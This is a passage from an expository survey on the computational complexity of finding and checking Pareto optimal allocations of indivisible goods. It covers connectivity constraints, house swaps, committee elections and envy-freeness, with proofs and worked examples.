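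If $r_a$ is less than $r_b$, then *b* can pay *a* directly, which is a one-for-many ring. If not, we can cancel the chain and $r_a$ of the small objects that *b* gives away, redirecting others so that only *a* receives fewer. Agent *a* then keeps a large object in place of $r_a$ small ones, which are worth the same to her. Agent *b* keeps $r_a$ small objects in place of one large object worth $r_b$ to her, which is no more than $r_a$. Nobody is worse off and fewer objects move, which contradicts the choice of the improvement. ∎

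The ratios must be whole numbers for this last step, because nobody can cancel 4/3 of an object.

### A test for whole-number ratios

To look for the rings, draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first holds an object that is large for the second. A search from each agent shows whom we can reach along the arrows. We then look for two patterns:

1. An object is small for its holder and large for another agent *b*, and starting from *b* we can reach an agent who holds a small object. This agent may be *b* herself or the holder we started from.
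2. We can reach agent *b* from an agent *a* with a lower ratio, and *b* holds at least $r_a$ objects that are small for her.

If neither pattern occurs, the allocation is Pareto optimal. In the example, o2 and o3 are the only small objects, and they are small for everyone, so the first pattern doesn't occur. The second does occur, because the arrows lead from agent 1 through agent 3 to agent 2, who has a higher ratio than agent 1 and holds two small objects. Jin and Tao require more than $r_a$ small objects in their description of this test, but the example shows that $r_a$ are enough.

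There are *n* searches, each through at most *n*(*n* − 1) arrows. Repeating the improvements also leads to a Pareto optimal allocation in polynomial time. A small-to-large ring raises the number of objects that are large for their holders, which can happen at most *m* times. A one-for-many ring that leaves this number unchanged moves a large object to an agent with a higher ratio, which can happen at most *nm* times before the number next rises.

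### Three large objects for four small ones

Suppose agent 1 has ratio 4/3 and agent 2 has a very slightly higher ratio. Agent 1 holds objects that are large for both, and agent 2 holds objects that are small for both. Each row of this table is a possible trade:

| Large objects that agent 1 gives up | Their value to her | Small objects she needs | Most that agent 2 will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/3 | 2 | 1 |
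| 2 | 8/3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16/3 | 6 | 5 |

Only the exchange of three large objects for four small ones works. With many agents of both kinds, a seller can sell the three large objects to three different buyers, and each buyer can buy from three different sellers. An improvement then requires a group of agents in which every seller sells exactly three large objects and every buyer buys exactly three. If we draw an edge for each possible sale, the sales in such a group form a 3-regular subgraph. Deciding whether a graph contains one is Plesník's NP-complete problem.

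Jin and Tao use this problem to prove that checking is coNP-complete when ratios may be fractional, even if only two different ratios occur. They start with a bipartite graph in which every vertex has at most four edges, and create an agent for each vertex. For each edge, they add an object that is large for the agents at its two ends and small for everyone else. The left agent holds this object at the start. Each right agent starts with four plain objects, which are small for everybody. Left agents have the ratio 4/3 and right agents have the ratio (4 + ε)/3, where ε is positive and less than 1/(3*m*), and *m* is the total number of objects.

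**Claim.** The starting allocation is not Pareto optimal if and only if the graph has a 3-regular subgraph.

*From a subgraph to an improvement.* A 3-regular subgraph has the same number of vertices on each side. Each left agent in it gives up three edge objects, worth 4 in total, and receives four plain objects. Each right agent gives up her four plain objects and receives three edge objects, worth 4 + ε.

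*From an improvement to a subgraph.* The sum of utilities can rise only if edge objects go to the right agents who find them large. Each such move adds ε/3, and together they add less than 1/9. Since nobody loses, each agent gains less than 1/9. If an edge object went to an agent for whom it is small, the sum would fall by 1/3, more than the other moves could add. So every edge object either stays where it is or goes to the agent at the other end of its edge.

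A left agent's utility is always a multiple of 1/3, so a gain of less than 1/9 must be zero. If she gives up *x* edge objects, she must therefore receive exactly 4*x*/3 small ones. She had at most four edge objects, so *x* is 0 or 3.

Suppose a right agent receives *x* edge objects and ends up with *y* fewer small objects. Her utility changes by

$$\frac{(4+\varepsilon)x}{3}-y=\frac{4x-3y}{3}+\frac{\varepsilon x}{3}.$$

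This change is at least 0 and less than 1/9. The last term is also less than 1/9, because *x* is at most 4. The fraction (4*x* − 3*y*)/3 therefore lies between −1/9 and 1/9, and since it is a multiple of 1/3, it must be zero. So *x* is again 0 or 3.

At least one edge object must move, since otherwise the sum of utilities couldn't rise. The moved edges therefore form a 3-regular subgraph. ∎

The smallest example has three vertices on each side and all nine possible edges, so there are six agents and 21 objects. With ε = 1/100, the right agents' ratio is 401/300. We can scale the utilities to 3 and 4 for the left agents and 300 and 401 for the right agents:

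| Agents | Start with | Total | End with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three left agents | three edge objects each | 12 each | four plain objects each | 12 each |
| three right agents | four plain objects each | 1,200 each | three edge objects each | 1,203 each |

If we remove any edge and its object, the starting allocation becomes Pareto optimal.

If ε is 1/(3*m* + 1), for example, the scaled utilities grow only in proportion to the number of objects, so checking is strongly coNP-complete. But the right agents' ratio approaches 4/3 as the graph grows, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast method for a fixed pair of ratios, such as 4/3 and 3/2.

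### Checking with additive utilities

If the number of agents is fixed, checking takes polynomial time for any two values per agent, including those with fractional ratios. We can use the method that lists all reachable totals, but record, for each agent, how many large and small objects she holds instead of her total. For *n* agents and *m* objects, the list has at most $(m+1)^{2n}$ entries, no matter how many digits the utilities have. For two agents and 100 objects, that is at most about 100 million entries.

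Bu and Tao classify the checking problem by the number of agents and the utilities they may have. The following table combines their results with those of Aziz and colleagues and of Jin and Tao:

| Utilities | Fixed number of agents, at least two | Any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| the same two values for all agents | polynomial time | polynomial time |
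| two positive values per agent, whole-number ratios | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| two positive values per agent, any ratios | polynomial time | strongly coNP-complete |
| whole numbers from 0 to a constant of at least 2 | polynomial time | strongly coNP-complete |
| lexicographic | linear time | linear time |
| any whole numbers | weakly coNP-complete, pseudo-polynomial time | strongly coNP-complete |

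## Richer utilities and constraints, where finding can be hard too

With additive utilities and no restrictions on bundles, finding a Pareto optimal allocation is easy even where checking is coNP-complete. The planner can decide about each object separately, or let each agent in turn take every remaining object she values. These methods can fail when an agent can't use a bundle with gaps in it, cares who receives an object she gives up, or values an object differently depending on what else she holds. Finding is then often hard too.

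### Repeated improvements and favourite outcomes

Repeating a method that returns a Pareto improvement whenever one exists leads from any starting allocation to a Pareto optimal one. *Computing Pareto Optimal Committees* (Aziz, Lang and Monnot, 2016) uses this argument for elections. If the method runs in polynomial time, the whole process does too only if the number of successive improvements is polynomial. So if that number is always polynomial and finding a Pareto optimal allocation is hard, finding an improvement must be hard too.

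Repeated Pareto improvements can take many steps to reach an optimal allocation. Suppose agent 2 holds three objects and values none of them, while agent 1 values them at 4, 2 and 1. Agent 1's utility can rise from 0 to 7 in steps of 1, and each step is a Pareto improvement. With 60 objects worth 1, 2, 4 and so on, there could be more than $10^{18}$ steps. This can't happen when utilities are small whole numbers, because every improvement raises the sum of utilities by at least 1.

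The second argument concerns an agent's favourite outcome, the best she could get under any allocation. She may have several that she likes equally.

**Lemma.** If some allocation gives every agent a favourite outcome, then every Pareto optimal allocation does.

*Proof.* Let *f* be an allocation that gives every agent a favourite outcome, and let *p* be one that leaves some agent short of hers. She is better off under *f* than under *p*, and nobody is worse off, so *f* dominates *p*. ∎

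A method that finds a Pareto optimal allocation therefore also lets us decide whether everyone can have a favourite outcome at once, because we can run it and check whether everyone has one. If that question is NP-hard and favourite outcomes are easy to recognize, then finding a Pareto optimal allocation is NP-hard too. *On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property* (2022) states this result for agents who split into groups, and credits it to earlier work.

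The argument does not work for additive utilities without constraints. An agent's favourite bundles are those that contain every object she values, so every agent can have a favourite bundle exactly when no two agents value the same object.

### Bundles without gaps

Igarashi and Peters (2018), in *Pareto-Optimal Allocation of Indivisible Goods with Connectivity Constraints*, place the objects on the vertices of a graph and require every bundle to be connected. For instance, time slots form a path, and an agent may have no use for two separate hours. Utilities are additive, and an allocation is Pareto optimal if no other connected allocation dominates it. Giving each object to the agent who values it most may produce disconnected bundles. Giving everything to one agent satisfies the constraint if the graph is connected, but it may waste objects that are worthless to her.

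On a path, finding is still easy. The planner picks an agent who values the leftmost object and gives her the shortest run of objects from the left end that contains everything she values. Then the planner does the same with the remaining agents and objects, and the last agent gets whatever is left. If nobody values the leftmost object, it can go to whoever gets the object beside it. Here is an example with three agents and five objects in a row:

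| | o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 | o5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Agent 1 gets o1, o2 and o3. If agent 2 goes next, she gets o4 and agent 3 gets o5, giving utilities of 2, 4 and 3. Only agent 2 values o2, but agent 1 can't keep both o1 and o3 without it.

The result is always Pareto optimal. In any improvement, the first agent must still hold everything she values, so she must hold at least her current run. The others then have no more objects to share than before, and the same reasoning applies to each later agent in turn.

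Starting at an end matters because if an agent in the middle chose first, her run could cut the path in two, and the other agents would have to divide themselves between the two pieces.

Finding a Pareto optimal allocation is also easy on a star, where one central object is joined to each of the others and there are no other connections. Only the agent who holds the centre can have more than one object. For each possible holder of the centre, a standard matching algorithm distributes the remaining objects to maximize the sum of utilities. The allocation with the highest sum among these *n* is Pareto optimal, because no other allocation has a higher sum.

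When the graph consists of many separate pieces, finding a Pareto optimal allocation is hard even if every piece is a path of three objects and every utility is 0 or 1. Igarashi and Peters show this using exact cover, the problem of deciding whether, given 3*r* elements and *s* sets of three elements each, some *r* of the sets contain every element exactly once.

They create a path of three objects for each set, with one object for each of its elements. Each element has an agent who assigns value 1 to every object representing that element. Another *s* − *r* extra agents value every object at 1. An element agent's connected bundle lies within one path, so her utility is at most 1. An extra agent's utility is at most 3, which she reaches by getting a whole path. If everyone reaches her maximum, the extra agents use up *s* − *r* paths, and the objects on the other *r* paths go one each to the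 3*r* element agents. The sets for those *r* paths form an exact cover. Conversely, any exact cover gives an allocation in which everyone reaches her maximum.

With elements 1 to 6 and sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, there are nine objects, six element agents and one extra agent. Everyone can get a favourite outcome, but only if the extra agent gets the path for {3, 4, 5}. By the lemma, every Pareto optimal allocation gives her that path. If the third set is {1, 5, 6} instead, any two sets overlap, so no allocation gives everyone a favourite outcome.

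To extend the proof to trees, Igarashi and Peters join the middle objects of all the paths to a new central object that nobody values. Because the agent who holds the centre can combine several paths, Igarashi and Peters make two copies of the construction, with agents who value only the objects in their own copy. Only one agent can hold the centre, so in at least one copy nobody does, and the proof works as before. A similar proof with more copies covers trees in which no object has more than three neighbours.

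When every utility is 0 or 1, both finding and checking are easy without the constraint. With the constraint, finding is hard on trees. Maximizing the sum of utilities is also hard there, because an allocation that does so is Pareto optimal. At most *m* improvements can follow one another, since each of the *m* objects contributes at most 1 to the sum. A fast test would let us construct improvements one after another until none remained, so Igarashi and Peters conclude that checking is hard on separate paths too. They left open whether finding is easy on cycles.

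### Swapping homes for a holiday

When each agent owns one object and receives one, searching for trading rings is enough both to find a Pareto optimal allocation and to check whether a given allocation is Pareto optimal. *The Temporary Exchange Problem* (Aziz and Lee, 2018) studies a version of this model in which agents swap houses for a limited time, so each agent also cares about who stays in her own house. An agent's outcome is therefore a pair, the house she gets and the guest she hosts.

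If agents may be indifferent between outcomes, finding a Pareto optimal allocation is NP-hard, even if each agent prefers only three outcomes to staying at home. The proof again reduces from exact cover. There is one agent per element, and the three agents in each set can trade houses in a cycle with a fixed direction. Each agent likes all the trades from her sets equally and prefers them to staying at home. If some of the sets form an exact cover, every agent can have a favourite outcome.

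The converse requires that no two sets share more than one element. Suppose agent *j* stays with *k* and hosts *i*, as in the swap for {*i*, *j*, *k*}. Since *k* hosts *j*, her swap must come from the only set that contains both of them. So *k* stays with *i*, and the three agents form a closed ring. Aziz and Lee do not state this condition, but without it four agents could sometimes form a ring that satisfies all of them even though no exact cover exists. Exact cover remains NP-complete under the condition.

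Without ties, the favourite-outcome argument no longer helps, because we only have to check whether the agents' unique favourites are compatible. Serial dictatorship then finds a Pareto optimal allocation quickly, because each agent has at most *n*² combinations of house and guest to consider and we can always complete a partial plan. However, some agents might prefer staying at home to the outcome they get.

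Checking can be hard even without ties. Aziz and Lee consider weak Pareto optimality, which only requires that no allocation makes every agent strictly better off. However we break the ties in the exact cover instances, some allocation makes every agent strictly better off than the starting allocation if and only if an exact cover exists. Testing whether the starting allocation is weakly Pareto optimal is therefore coNP-complete. The starting allocation is not Pareto optimal, because the three agents in any one set could swap.

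Finding a Pareto optimal allocation becomes easy again if each agent ranks houses and guests separately, and a change counts as an improvement for her only if neither her house nor her guest gets worse and at least one gets better. Aziz and Lee start by requiring only that nobody gets a worse house or guest than she has at the start. They then raise one agent's minimum for houses or for guests by one step, and keep the change if some allocation still meets all the minimums. Testing this is a matching problem, in which agent *i* can stay with agent *j* if *j*'s house meets *i*'s minimum for houses and *i* meets *j*'s minimum for guests. When no minimum can rise further, any allocation that meets them all is Pareto optimal, since an improvement on it would allow some minimum to rise.

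Assigning roommates is a harder problem, which Cseh, Fleiner and Harján (2019) study in *Pareto optimal coalitions of fixed size*. Students fill rooms of given sizes and judge a room by their best or their worst roommate. Checking whether an assignment is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete in all 16 variants they consider, even with three-person rooms and complete rankings without ties. Serial dictatorship finds a Pareto optimal assignment in three of the variants. If students may reject some roommates, even deciding whether any permissible assignment exists is NP-complete.

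### Objects whose value depends on other objects

Utilities under which two objects can be worth more or less together than apart are called 2-additive, and have the form

$$u_i(S)=\sum_{o\in S}w_i(o)+\sum_{\{o,o'\}\subseteq S}w_i(o,o').$$

In *k*-additive utilities, sets of up to *k* objects can have weights of their own. The weight of a pair is positive for two matching shoes, for example, and negative for two umbrellas. *Multiagent resource allocation in k-additive domains* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues, 2008) examines the complexity of dividing objects among agents with such utilities. Checking Pareto optimality was already known to be hard for 2-additive utilities before de Keijzer proved it hard for additive ones.

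A short proof shows why synergies make checking harder. Deciding whether a graph has *k* vertices with no edge between any two of them is NP-complete. We add *k* − 1 new vertices to the graph, each joined to every old vertex but not to the other new ones, and let the vertices be the objects. Agent 2's utility is the number of objects she holds, and agent 1's is the number of edges with at least one end in her bundle. Agent 1's utility is 2-additive, because we can count the edges at each of her vertices and subtract 1 for every edge counted twice.

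Agent 1 starts with all the old vertices and agent 2 with the *k* − 1 new ones. Every edge has an old vertex at one end, so agent 1 already has her maximum utility. A Pareto improvement would have to give agent 2 at least *k* vertices with no edge between them. These can't mix old and new vertices, and there are too few new ones, so they must all be old. The starting allocation is therefore Pareto optimal exactly when the old vertices contain no such set. The utilities here are no larger than the number of edges, and with additive utilities of this size, checking would be easy for two agents.

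Finding a Pareto optimal allocation is still easy in these instances, because agent 2 gains from every object, so we can give her everything. The same works whenever some agent always gains from an additional object, however complicated the utilities are. Finding one can only be hard if every agent can be at least as well off with some of the objects as with all of them.

This is the case in a construction that Bu and Tao use for two agents with monotone utilities, which means only that an additional object never makes a bundle worse. They start from a logical formula with *v* variables in which each clause has three literals, and create two objects for each variable *x*, one for *x* and one for not-*x*:

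- Agent 1's utility is 1 if she holds at least one object for every variable and at least one literal from every clause. Otherwise it is 0.
- Agent 2's utility is the number of variables for which she holds at least one object.

One more object never raises either agent's utility by more than 1. Bu and Tao take an allocation with utilities 0 and *v*, such as the one that gives everything to agent 2. A Pareto improvement must raise agent 1's utility to 1 and keep agent 2's at *v*. Each agent then has exactly one object for each variable, and agent 1's objects correspond to an assignment that satisfies the formula. Checking Pareto optimality is therefore coNP-complete.

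In this construction, agent 1 values its favourite outcomes at 1 and agent 2 values its favourites at *v*. Some allocation gives both agents a favourite outcome exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, so finding a Pareto optimal allocation is also NP-hard, even for two agents.

Synergies can also make it hard to find a Pareto optimal allocation on paths and stars, where connectivity alone does not. Igarashi and Peters prove this for 2-additive utilities. In the star case, one agent's utility counts edges, as above, and each of the others wants any one object. Every agent can get a favourite outcome exactly when a small enough set of vertices touches every edge.

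### Agents placed on a network

In some allocation problems, agents receive positions, and their utilities depend on where others are placed. *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who each occupy one vertex of a graph, such as an office in an irregular building. Some vertices may stay empty, and an agent's utility depends only on how many neighbouring vertices are occupied.

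If two agents trade places, the set of occupied vertices stays the same, so the swap affects nobody else. The agents can therefore keep making swaps that help one of the two without hurting the other. Each agent's utility takes at most *n* different values, so this process ends after at most *n*(*n* − 1) swaps. The same bound applies to Pareto improvements of any kind. The difficulty is finding improvements that move many agents at once.

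Deligkas and colleagues prove this with the clique problem, which asks whether a graph has *k* vertices that are all joined to one another. They add to the given graph a separate group of *k* vertices with every possible edge between them except one. Each of *k* agents has a utility of 1 if all the other agents are her neighbours and 0 otherwise. The agents start on the separate group, where the two who are not neighbours have a utility of 0 and the other *k* − 2 have 1.

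In an improvement, at least *k* − 1 agents must have all the others as neighbours. The last agent then does too, so all *k* agents are neighbours of one another, which is possible only on a clique in the original graph. Checking is therefore coNP-hard, even though all agents have the same utility function and it takes only two values.

Finding a Pareto optimal allocation is hard too, because if we place the *k* agents on the original graph alone, all of them can have a favourite outcome exactly when the graph contains a clique of size *k*.

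One can always check by trying every placement, but for ten agents with the same utility function and 100 vertices, that means considering about 17 trillion sets of vertices. In a July 2026 paper, Deligkas and colleagues conclude that no checking method is much faster than this in general, if the exponential time hypothesis holds. Fortnow has since reported a proof, published in October 2026, that the hypothesis is false, which would remove the basis for this conclusion.

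Deligkas and colleagues show a weaker result that does not need the exponential time hypothesis. Unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal, checking can't have a running time like $2^n$ times the cube of the number of vertices, in which the number of agents $n$ appears only in a separate factor. Such a running time would be practical for small groups in large buildings. The assumption that the two classes differ is weaker than the exponential time hypothesis, so it could be true even if the hypothesis is false.

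### Objects valued in several dimensions

Sometimes one number per object isn't enough. A server offers memory and bandwidth, and a planner may not want to trade one against the other. Kawase, Roy and Sanpui (2026), in *Simultaneously Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Items Across Multiple Dimensions*, give each agent an additive utility in every dimension. They compare allocations in three ways, and the difficulty depends on which one we choose:

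| An improvement must raise at least one of these and lower none | Finding | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| each agent's total in each dimension | polynomial time | coNP-complete, even with one dimension |
| the sum of all agents' totals in each dimension | polynomial time | polynomial time with one dimension, coNP-complete with two |
| the smallest agent's total in each dimension | NP-hard, even with one dimension | coNP-complete |

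For the first two comparisons, the planner can find a Pareto optimal allocation by giving each object to an agent with the highest total value for it, summed over all dimensions. This maximizes the total value over all agents and dimensions. Any improvement would have to raise that total, so none is possible.

With one dimension, the second comparison only requires checking whether the sum of utilities is as large as possible, which we can do separately for each object. With two dimensions and two agents, we can let agent 1 value objects only in the first dimension and agent 2 only in the second. The sum in each dimension is then the utility of a single agent, so the comparison becomes the ordinary checking problem for two agents. Kawase and colleagues use such an instance, based on PARTITION, in their proof.

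The easy methods fail for the third comparison because the smallest total is not a sum of one term per object. With one dimension, we would have to maximize the worst-off agent's utility. For two agents with the same utilities, this would show whether the objects can be split into two halves of equal value.

### Electing a committee

In an election, all the agents share one outcome, a committee of *k* members from a list of *m* candidates. Aziz, Lang and Monnot assume that each agent ranks the candidates, possibly with ties, and consider several ways of comparing committees on that basis:

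| An agent compares two committees by | Finding | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| all members, matched one to one | linear time | coNP-complete |
| the number of members from her top group, then from the next group, and so on | linear time | coNP-complete |
| her best member | NP-hard | coNP-complete |
| her worst member | polynomial time | polynomial time |

In the first row, an agent finds one committee at least as good as another if she can pair their members so that she likes each member of the first at least as much as the member paired with them. We can find a Pareto optimal committee by having every agent give the candidates points in line with her ranking, then electing the *k* candidates with the most points. A Pareto improvement would need a higher total, and no committee has one. This applies the method of giving each object to whoever values it most to candidates.

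Checking is hard even if each agent only approves or disapproves of candidates and approves at most three. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether *k* vertices of a graph can touch every edge. The candidates are the vertices and *k* others, $d_1$ to $d_k$. Each edge has *k* agents, and the *i*-th approves the two ends of the edge and $d_i$. One extra agent approves only the two ends of one particular edge. The committee to check is $d_1$ to $d_k$, so each edge agent approves one member and the extra agent approves none.

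Any other committee of *k* members leaves out some $d_i$. If nobody is worse off, the committee must include an end of every edge to satisfy that edge's *i*-th agent. Conversely, *k* vertices that touch every edge satisfy all the edge agents and give the further agent a member she approves. If each agent approves at most two candidates, an improvement can be found in polynomial time.

The favourite-outcome argument applies if agents care only about the best committee member in their view. Suppose again that agents only approve or disapprove of candidates. A committee with at least one approved member for every agent is a favourite outcome for everyone, and deciding whether one exists is the NP-complete hitting set problem.

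If each agent cares only about the committee member she ranks lowest, we can test whether agent *i* can gain without anyone losing. We cross out every candidate whom some agent ranks below that agent's current worst member, and every candidate whom agent *i* ranks level with her own. If at least *k* candidates remain, any *k* of them form an improvement. Each agent's worst member can improve fewer than *m* times, so there can be at most *nm* improvements in a row. Repeating the test for every agent until none can gain therefore finds a Pareto optimal committee in polynomial time.

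## Asking for an allocation that is Pareto optimal and also fair

Giving everything to one agent is usually Pareto optimal, but few people would call it fair. Someone who wants both properties can't rely on the easy methods for finding a Pareto optimal allocation. They may have to check many fair allocations for Pareto optimality, and this checking problem is coNP-complete.

### Envy-freeness

An allocation *p* is envy-free if no agent values another agent's bundle above her own:

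$$u_i(p(i))\ge u_i(p(j))\quad\text{for all agents } i \text{ and } j.$$

Each agent judges all the bundles by her own utilities, so the definition does not compare one person's utility with another's. Some instances have no envy-free allocation, for example one object and two agents who both want it. The example with three agents and five objects has none either. Agent 1 values o1 at 16 and the other four objects together at 15, so she must have o1. Agent 2 values o1 at 10 and needs three of the other four objects to reach 10, which leaves one for agent 3. Agent 3 values o1 at 6, and o4 is the only remaining object she values that much, so she must have o4. Agent 2 then holds o2, o3 and o5, which agent 3 values at 7, more than she values o4, so agent 3 envies agent 2.

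Deciding whether an envy-free allocation exists is NP-complete even for two agents. If both have the same utilities, an envy-free allocation must split the objects into two sets of equal value, and deciding whether such a split exists is the PARTITION problem.

### "There is an allocation that no allocation dominates"

An envy-free allocation *p* is also Pareto optimal if, for every allocation *q*, *q* does not dominate *p*. Asking whether such a *p* exists therefore combines a "there is" claim with a "for every" claim. NP questions involve only the first kind of claim, and coNP questions only the second. Questions of the form "is there an *x* such that every *y* passes a quick test?" make up a larger class, $\Sigma_2^p$. It is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes in which each level allows one more switch between "there is" and "for every". A chess problem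 has the same form when the task is to decide whether White has a move to which Black has no good reply.

The class $\Sigma_2^p$ contains both NP and coNP. If a problem that is complete for it had short proofs of its "yes" answers, or of its "no" answers, NP and coNP would be the same class. A single integer programme of reasonable size can only express an NP question, so someone using integer programming software would have to find an envy-free allocation, check whether it can be improved, rule it out if so, and start again, possibly a huge number of times.

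Sylvain Bouveret and Jérôme Lang proved in 2008 that the question is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$ when an additional object adds 0 or 1 to a bundle's value, depending on what else is in the bundle. They left additive utilities open. De Keijzer proved the same for additive utilities in *Three New Complexity Results for Resource Allocation Problems*, but his proof needs many agents and utilities that grow with the input. In September 2026, Bu and Tao settled the cases with a fixed number of agents and with few values. These are their results for additive utilities:

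| Agents | Utilities | Envy-free and Pareto optimal | Envy-free and largest sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| any fixed number | whole numbers up to a constant | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| two | any whole numbers | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| a larger fixed number | any whole numbers | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | NP-complete |
| unlimited | 0 and 1 | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| unlimited | 0, 1 and 2 | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | NP-complete |

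The polynomial-time results come from the method that lists all achievable totals, but here each entry must also record how much each agent values every other agent's bundle. For three heirs who rate 60 pieces of furniture from 0 to 2, the bound on the list's length is about $3\times10^{12}$, so the method is hardly practical.

### Why two agents are a special case

With two agents, an allocation is envy-free when each agent gets at least half of what all the objects are worth to her. Pareto improvements never make an agent worse off, so they lead from any envy-free allocation to one that is Pareto optimal and still envy-free. Any envy-free allocation, Pareto optimal or not, therefore proves that an allocation with both properties exists, so deciding whether one exists is in NP.

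With more agents, an improvement for two of them can make a third envious:

| | o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 | o5 | o6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The allocation (o1 o2 | o3 o4 | o5 | o6) is envy-free, with utilities 2, 2, 1 and 1. Agents 1 and 2 can both raise their utility to 3 by swapping o2 and o3. But agents 3 and 4 would then envy agent 1, because they value o1 and o3 together at 2 and their own items at only 1.

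No other allocation does better. Only agents 3 and 4 value o5 and o6, so they hold both in any Pareto optimal allocation. They have the same utilities, so their totals must be equal if neither envies the other, and they hold either both o1 and o3 or neither.

- If they hold both, agent 1 has at most o2, worth 1 to her, and envies whoever has o3.
- If they hold neither, agents 1 and 2 must have one each, since agents 3 and 4 would envy anyone who had both. Agent 2 has no use for o1, so she has o3, along with o4, which only she values. If she also had o2, agent 1 would envy her. That leaves only the allocation we started with, which is not Pareto optimal.

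This instance therefore has an envy-free allocation, but none that is also Pareto optimal.

### Six agents and two lists of numbers

Bu and Tao prove $\Sigma_2^p$-completeness for a fixed number of agents using a construction with six agents. This construction does not by itself settle whether the problem is also $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for three, four or five.

They start from two lists of whole numbers and a target. Can we select numbers from the first list so that no selection from the second list brings the sum to exactly the target? With the lists {1} and {2, 3} and the target 4, we can do this by selecting nothing from the first list, because the second list gives only the sums 0, 2, 3 and 5. With the target 3 we can't. If we select nothing from the first list, 3 from the second list reaches the target, and if we select 1, adding 2 reaches it.

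Each number becomes a pair of objects whose values differ by that number. Both objects in a pair also carry a large additional value. These additional values differ so much between pairs that a bundle can reach the amounts in the proof only if it has the right number of objects from each pair. Four of the six agents, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, matter most. The other two hold one valuable object each, and *A* and *B* would envy them unless their own bundles were worth enough. This forces *A* to take exactly one object from each first-list pair, while *B* gets the other one and both objects of every second-list pair. The allocation can then vary only in which object *A* takes from each first-list pair, and her choices amount to a selection from the first list.

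*C* holds an object *g* that *B* values 1/3 more than *C* does. *B* would trade objects from her pairs for *g*. Both agents value those objects at the same whole numbers, so the trade works only if the objects are worth exactly as much as *g* is to *B*. *B* has only one object from each first-list pair, so she can choose only among the second-list objects. Such a trade exists if and only if some selection from the second list brings *A*'s selection to the target.

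If the payment exists, the allocation is not Pareto optimal. Carrying out the trade would create envy, because *D* has the same utilities as *C* and would envy her gain of 1/3. An envy-free and Pareto optimal allocation therefore exists exactly when *A* can choose so that no selection from the second list reaches the target.

### Using envy to limit an agent's utility

When there are many agents and all utilities are 0, 1 or 2, Bu and Tao use a graph problem instead of the sums. Their proof must keep certain agents' utilities within limits, and they show how to use envy to enforce those limits.

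Suppose an agent values all the objects together at 20 and we want her to receive at most 5. We add 21 new agents with her utilities and 105 new objects, which are worth 1 each to the new agents and nothing to anyone else. The new agents have the same utilities, so they must have equal totals if none envies another. All the objects together are worth 125 to each of them, which is not enough for 21 agents to have 6 each, so each has at most 5. Pareto optimality requires all 105 new objects to go to the new agents, so each has exactly 5. If the original agent had more than 5, the new agents would envy her.

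A similar construction guarantees an agent a minimum value, say 5. We add five new agents, and 25 new objects that are worth 1 each to her and to the new agents. If the new agents got fewer than five new objects each, at least five would be left for her, and they would envy her. So they get five each, and she must get at least 5 from the original objects to avoid envying them.

### Why the largest sum is an easier demand

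When utilities are additive, we can check in one pass through the objects whether an allocation has the largest sum of utilities. We can also check in polynomial time whether it is envy-free, so deciding whether an allocation with both properties exists is in NP. When all utilities are 0 or 1, deciding whether an envy-free and Pareto optimal allocation exists is also in NP.

Even when the largest sum is hard to recognize, it is a single number, so we can search for it by repeatedly halving the range. For each candidate *t*, we ask whether any allocation has a sum of at least *t*, and whether any envy-free allocation does. If the two answers ever differ, no envy-free allocation has the largest sum. For sums of up to $10^{30}$, this takes about 200 NP questions. There is no comparable shortcut for Pareto optimality, because two allocations may each be better for different people. Bu and Tao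 prove that with general utilities, where we assume only that extra objects never hurt, deciding whether some envy-free allocation is Pareto optimal is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete even for two agents.

### Envy up to one object

Because envy-free allocations often don't exist, researchers use weaker conditions. An allocation is envy-free up to one object if, whenever one agent envies another, we can end the envy by removing one object from the other's bundle. In the example with three agents and five objects, *q* = (o1 | o2 o3 o5 | o4) has this property. Agent 3 values her own bundle at 6 and agent 2's at 7, but without o3, agent 2's bundle is worth 4 to her.

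There is always an allocation in which any envy one agent has toward another ends when one object is removed from the other's share. To find one, let the agents take turns in a fixed order, picking one object at a time. Each agent likes her pick in any round at least as much as another agent's pick in the next round, so removing the other agent's first pick ends any envy. But the result may not be Pareto optimal, and improving it can create envy that removing one object doesn't end.

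Ioannis Caragiannis and coauthors proved that when utilities are additive, some allocation always has both properties. If some allocation gives every agent a positive utility, an allocation that maximizes the product of the agents' utilities has both.

*Pareto optimality.* A Pareto improvement would raise the product.

*Envy.* Suppose that agent *i* envies agent *j*. Among the objects in *j*'s bundle that *i* values, let *g* be the one with the smallest ratio $u_j(g)/u_i(g)$. Write *a* for $u_i(g)$, *b* for $u_j(g)$, and $U_i$ and $U_j$ for the two agents' utilities. Moving *g* to *i* can't raise the product, so $(U_i+a)(U_j-b)\le U_iU_j$, which simplifies to

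$$a\,U_j\le b\,(U_i+a).$$

Since *g* has the smallest ratio, $U_j$ is at least *b*/*a* times what *i* thinks *j*'s bundle is worth. Substituting this shows that $U_i+a$ is at least *i*'s value for *j*'s bundle, so her envy disappears when we remove *g*. (If *b* were 0, the inequality would force $U_j$ to be 0.) ∎

*Improved Parallel Algorithms for EF1 Allocations* (2026) notes that finding the allocation with the largest product is APX-hard, which means that even getting within a certain fixed factor of that product is NP-hard. In the example, the largest product is 16 × 8 × 9 = 1,152, from (o1 | o2 o5 | o3 o4). This allocation has no supporting weights, because agent 1 could trade part of o1 for agent 2's o2 and both would gain.

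### Searching only among allocations with weights

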